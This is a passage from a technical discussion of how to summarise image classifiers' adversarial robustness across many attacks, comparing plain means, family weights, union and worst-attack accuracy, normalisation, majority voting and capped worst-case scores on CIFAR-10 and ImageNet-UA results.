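MAAT-Max wins on the plain mean but loses when the non-norm-bounded family gets less than about 59% of the weight, as it does when the families count equally. MAAT-Max does better on the non-norm-bounded family, but it was also trained on StAdv and ReColorAdv, which make up half of that family.

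Equal family weights are no more neutral than a plain mean, because they depend on how the attacks are divided into families. ReColorAdv limits how far pixel values can move, so an evaluator could reasonably place it with the norm-bounded attacks. Each family would then have three attacks, so equal family weights would give the same result as the plain mean, and MAAT-Max would rank first again.

Giving each attack family equal weight moves MAAT-Max from sixth to eighth among the 16 defences but leaves the others in the same relative order. The plain mean is therefore a usable guide to large differences, such as the one between PGD (27.9) and perceptual adversarial training with variation regularisation (47.8).

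The weights matter more for the predicted ceiling of 52% on the threat-shift score of L∞-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. Extending the trend line for each family to perfect seen robustness gives:

- norm-bounded: 0.66 × 100 + 13.11 ≈ 79%
- non-norm-bounded: 0.37 × 100 + 0.67 ≈ 38%

The plain mean gives a ceiling of about 52%, because it combines two attacks that average 79% with four that average 38%. Weighting the two families equally would raise the ceiling to about 58%. Even the 38% averages very different predictions, since the line for ReColorAdv passes 100% while those for PPGD, StAdv and LPA end at 18%, 12% and 2%. The lines predict a classifier that withstands some attacks very well and fails almost completely under others, rather than one that withstands about half of everything, as a ceiling of 52% suggests.

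### Two searches of one set

PPGD and LPA search the same threat model, so a classifier is not robust on a picture that survives PPGD but not LPA. The evaluator should therefore count a picture as correct only if it survives both attacks, as Dai and colleagues do in MultiRobustBench.

Averaging accuracy over two attacks gives the classifier credit when one attack misses a harmful image that the other finds. Laidlaw and colleagues found that AlexNet-bounded PAT had 26.6% accuracy under PPGD and 9.8% under LPA. The average is 18.2%, but the classifier was correct under both attacks on at most 9.8% of images.

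Counting the two LPIPS searches separately also gives LPIPS changes one-third of the weight in the threat-shift score, instead of the one-fifth they would get if each of the five threat models counted once. Since L∞-trained classifiers do badly under both searches, counting both lowers their scores. Dropping PPGD, usually the weaker search, would raise the predicted ceiling from 52% to about 58%, or to 54% if ReColorAdv is capped at 100%.

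MAAT-Max would probably still be ahead of PGD after the correction. Its six accuracies add up to 13 points more than PGD's, and the merger would lower its score only slightly, because Laidlaw and colleagues measured accuracies of only 8.6% under PPGD and 1.1% under LPA for what appears to be the same classifier.

Attacks can also be similar without sharing a threat model, as Elastic and StAdv are. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) study how to weight such near-duplicates in a benchmark. They place the tasks in a space where similar tasks lie close together, and let close neighbours share weight. Adding a near-copy of one task should then leave the weights of distant tasks almost unchanged.

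Splitting the weight equally between groups can make the weights jump suddenly. Suppose Elastic stands apart from Fog, Snow and Gabor, which lie close together. Elastic gets half the weight. If Snow and Gabor are much closer to each other than to Fog, Fog gets a quarter and the other two get an eighth each. If the three are equally far apart, each gets a sixth. As all three move closer together, the two arrangements become almost identical, but their weights stay different. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore use a looser rule that lets weights change only near the added task.

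Their method requires a measure of distance between tasks, which they leave the benchmark's designer to choose. For attacks, the designer could use the correlation between attacks' scores across classifiers, as Kang and colleagues did in 2019 to find redundant attacks.

### What UA2 leaves out

On ImageNet-UA, the eight accuracies behind each mean vary widely. The table compares UA2 with worst-attack accuracy for four classifiers.

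| Classifier | UA2 | Worst-attack accuracy | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 27.7 | 14.2 | Snow |
| ViT-base, L∞ (4/255) | 25.8 | 8.1 | Kaleidoscope |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ (4/255) | 22.3 | 2.5 | Kaleidoscope |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 19.2 | 0.0 | JPEG |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ. ConvNeXt-V2-large has more than two-thirds of DINOv2's UA2, yet an attacker who chooses the JPEG attack can fool it on every image. The ViT is about 2 points behind DINOv2 on average and 6 points behind in the worst case.

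The full list of accuracies is sometimes enough to rank two classifiers without weighting the attacks. The ViT beats the L2-trained ResNet-50 under all eight attacks, so it ranks higher however often each attack occurs. But none of the four classifiers in the table beats another under every attack, so ranking them requires judging which attacks matter.

### Six summaries of the same tests

Laidlaw and colleagues published detailed enough CIFAR-10 results to compare several summaries over the same four attacks: L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv. Three classifiers in the table were trained on all four. "Random" used one randomly chosen attack at each step, "average" minimised the average loss over the four, and "maximum" minimised the highest loss. Manifold regularisation used random changes and no adversarial examples. The normalised mean divides each accuracy by that of a classifier trained on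 that attack alone, then averages the four ratios.

| Training | Plain mean | Norm-bounded mean | Non-norm-bounded mean | Normalised mean | Worst attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.4 | 22.7 | 24.1 | 42 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Average | 41.2 | 39.8 | 42.6 | 75 | 20.3 | 14.7 |
| Maximum | 40.0 | 28.1 | 51.9 | 72 | 25.7 | 21.4 |
| Manifold regularisation | 42.9 | 40.1 | 45.8 | 79 | 28.4 | 21.2 |

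Average training gives a higher plain mean than maximum training but clearly lower union accuracy, as their training objectives would lead one to expect. Training on the average loss therefore suits a developer who wants a high mean, while training on the highest loss suits one worried about an attacker who tries every attack.

The family means show a difference that the plain mean hides. Average training does about equally well in both families, while maximum training does much better against the non-norm-bounded attacks. But a family mean can also hide large differences between attacks. Average training's 42.6% against the non-norm-bounded attacks is the mean of 20.3% under StAdv and 64.8% under ReColorAdv.

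### Bounding union accuracy

Union accuracy is the right score against an attacker who runs every attack in the suite and keeps whatever works. Computing it requires a record of which images the classifier got wrong under each attack. A reader who has only the published accuracies can bound it but not compute it exactly.

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 unaltered pictures correctly. Attack A leaves 70 correct and attack B leaves 60, so A fools it on 20 pictures and B on 30. If A's 20 are all among B's 30, then 60 pictures survive both attacks. If the two groups do not overlap, 90 − 20 − 30 = 40 survive. In general, with c for accuracy on unaltered pictures and a_i for accuracy under attack i:

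max(0, c − [(c − a₁) + … + (c − a_k)]) ≤ union accuracy ≤ min(a₁, …, a_k)

The lower limit assumes that no attack corrects a picture the classifier already gets wrong. If a third attack leaves 50 pictures correctly classified, it fools the classifier on 40, and union accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 50%, while the plain mean falls only from 65% to 60%. With four or more strong attacks, the lower limit is usually zero, so the published accuracies give only an upper limit.

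Measured union accuracies tend to be well above what we would expect if the attacks succeeded independently. For AlexNet-bounded PAT, multiplying the four survival rates among correctly labelled pictures predicts a union accuracy of about 11%. The measured value was 27.8%, just below the upper limit of 28.7% set by the worst single attack. Evidently, some pictures withstand all four attacks, while others are vulnerable to several. This overlap differs between classifiers, so worst-attack accuracy cannot replace a measured union accuracy.

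### When one attack decides the score

Worst-attack and union accuracy don't assume that attackers choose at random, but a single attack with a badly set budget can determine both. LPA at 0.5 defeats nearly every L∞-trained classifier in OODRobustBench, so a worst-case score over the six attacks would be close to zero for almost all of these classifiers, regardless of their accuracy under the other five.

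Dai and colleagues describe an extreme case in which one attack is so strong that even the best classifier trained on it can only guess among K classes. Every classifier's union accuracy will then stay below 1/K. In their experiments on extra training data, the Elastic attack largely determined the overall worst-case trend.

Worst-case scores can also only fall or stay the same as the evaluator adds attacks. A classifier with 20% union accuracy over four attacks may be more robust than one with 25% over two, so these scores are comparable only within one suite. The mean can rise or fall as attacks are added. For example, a ninth, mild attack on which the ViT was 70% accurate would raise its average from 25.8% to 30.7% without any change to the classifier.

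An error in measuring accuracy under one attack can also distort a minimum more than a mean. If a better search reduced DINOv2's doubtful JPEG accuracy from 14.3% to zero, its UA2 would fall by less than two points, but its worst-attack accuracy would fall from 14.2% to zero. This sensitivity is partly a virtue, because the evaluator should want to know about such a failure. But it also makes a worst-case score unreliable if the search for any attack in the suite is weak.

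### Normalising, voting and gaming

Normalised scores such as the competitiveness ratio account for differences in difficulty between attacks by dividing a classifier's accuracy by a specialist's. The ranking of classifiers can then depend on whether the division comes before or after the averaging. Suppose specialists reach 80% under one attack and 20% under another, while classifier X scores 60% and 5% and classifier Y scores 40% and 12%. Dividing first gives X an average of 50% and Y 55%, but averaging first gives X 65% and Y 52%.

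| Summary | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 32.5 | 26 |
| Sum of accuracies divided by sum of specialists' accuracies | 65 | 52 |
| Average of the two ratios | 50 | 55 |

The average of ratios puts Y first because 12% is a good result on the harder attack. Dai and colleagues tried both kinds of normalisation on their leaderboard. The top three classifiers kept their order on average scores, but dividing the lowest accuracy by the specialists' lowest accuracy reversed their order on worst-case scores.

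Research on other benchmarks has raised similar doubts about averaging. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies voting theory to benchmarks. It describes ranking by the mean as an implicit utilitarian principle, which can let a few outlying tasks dominate the ranking, and it studies majority rankings instead. In a majority ranking of robustness, each attack would count as one vote for the classifier with the higher accuracy, regardless of the size of the lead.

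If models were compared in pairs, with the win going to the one that is more accurate under more attacks, DINOv2 would still come first on ImageNet-UA. ConvNeXt-V2-large would come second, beating the ViT by five attacks to three, even though its UA2 is 6.6 points lower and its accuracy under JPEG is 0.0%. Ignoring the size of each lead avoids comparing accuracy points across attacks, but it also discards the ViT's 52.6-point lead under JPEG. Majorities can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *Beyond Arrow* proves that this kind of ranking behaves well if the individual rankings meet certain conditions, for example if they are similar enough to one another.

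A developer can also raise a mean easily by specialising. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's m tasks a developer must train on to reach first place. Under the mean, the developer picks the tasks whose scores would improve most with training, largest gain first, until the gains add up to m times the gap to the leader's mean.

To match DINOv2 on UA2, the ViT's developer needs to gain 15.3 percentage points of accuracy, summed over the attacks. Raising accuracy under Kaleidoscope from 8.1% to 23.4% would be enough if the other accuracies did not fall. To match DINOv2 on worst-attack accuracy, the developer would have to raise accuracy under Kaleidoscope, Pixel and Glitch. ImageNet-UA forbids training on its core attacks, but developers can still favour methods that happen to help against one of them.

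Another proposal, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer review, sets the weights by treating evaluation as a game. One player chooses among the classifiers and the other among the tasks, and the weights are the task player's best mixed strategy. If the classifiers are DINOv2 and the ViT, the attacker would use Pixel about 71% of the time and Snow 29%, and both classifiers would average 16.3%. These weights reflect an attacker who chooses attacks by their success but doesn't know which classifier is in use. Adding a classifier can change the weights, and scores computed with the old weights would then not be comparable with new ones.

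### Between the mean and the worst case

An evaluator who does not know the attack frequencies can avoid assuming either equal shares or a perfectly informed attacker. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, do this for random changes to pixels. Earlier work measured how often a classifier stays correct under a fixed kind of noise. Their score is instead the lowest expected accuracy over a whole set Ω of permitted noise distributions:

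score = min over ω in Ω of the average over δ drawn from ω of 1{f(x + δ) = y}

They proved that this score lies between the worst-case accuracy and the accuracy under any one distribution in the set. If the set contains every distribution within the budget, the score equals the worst-case accuracy, because one of them always produces the most harmful change.

In practice, they trained a small network to produce a mixture of Gaussian distributions that makes the classifier fail as often as possible. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 16/255, as a percentage of the pictures that the model labels correctly when they are unaltered.

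| Changes to the pixels | Still correct |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 95.3 |
| Learned distribution | 76.3 |
| AutoAttack | 0.0 |

The 76.3% is less conservative than it appears. Wang and colleagues proved that a distribution that can adapt to each picture can do at least as much damage as one that cannot. But in their tests with seven Gaussian components, accuracy was 84.2% when the noise could depend on the picture and 73.3% when it could not, so their search must have missed more harmful distributions. The lowest accuracy they found was 64.9%, with noise that depended only on the correct label.

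The same idea works for a suite of attacks, where the minimum is much easier to compute. The evaluator sets a cap on how common any one attack can be, then takes the lowest weighted mean accuracy the cap allows. With eight attacks, a cap of one-eighth gives the plain mean, and no cap gives worst-attack accuracy. A cap of one-quarter gives the mean of the four lowest accuracies, which is 15.9% for DINOv2, 13.3% for the ViT, 9.5% for ConvNeXt-base and 8.9% for ConvNeXt-V2-large.

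An attack with a badly set budget then carries at most a quarter of the weight, and a high score under an easy attack cannot make up for failures elsewhere. The cap is a guess about attackers, so the evaluator should report scores for several caps alongside the full list of accuracies. A capped score also does not correct for weak searches. If DINOv2's true accuracy under JPEG were zero, its score at a cap of one-quarter would be 12.3%, below the ViT's.
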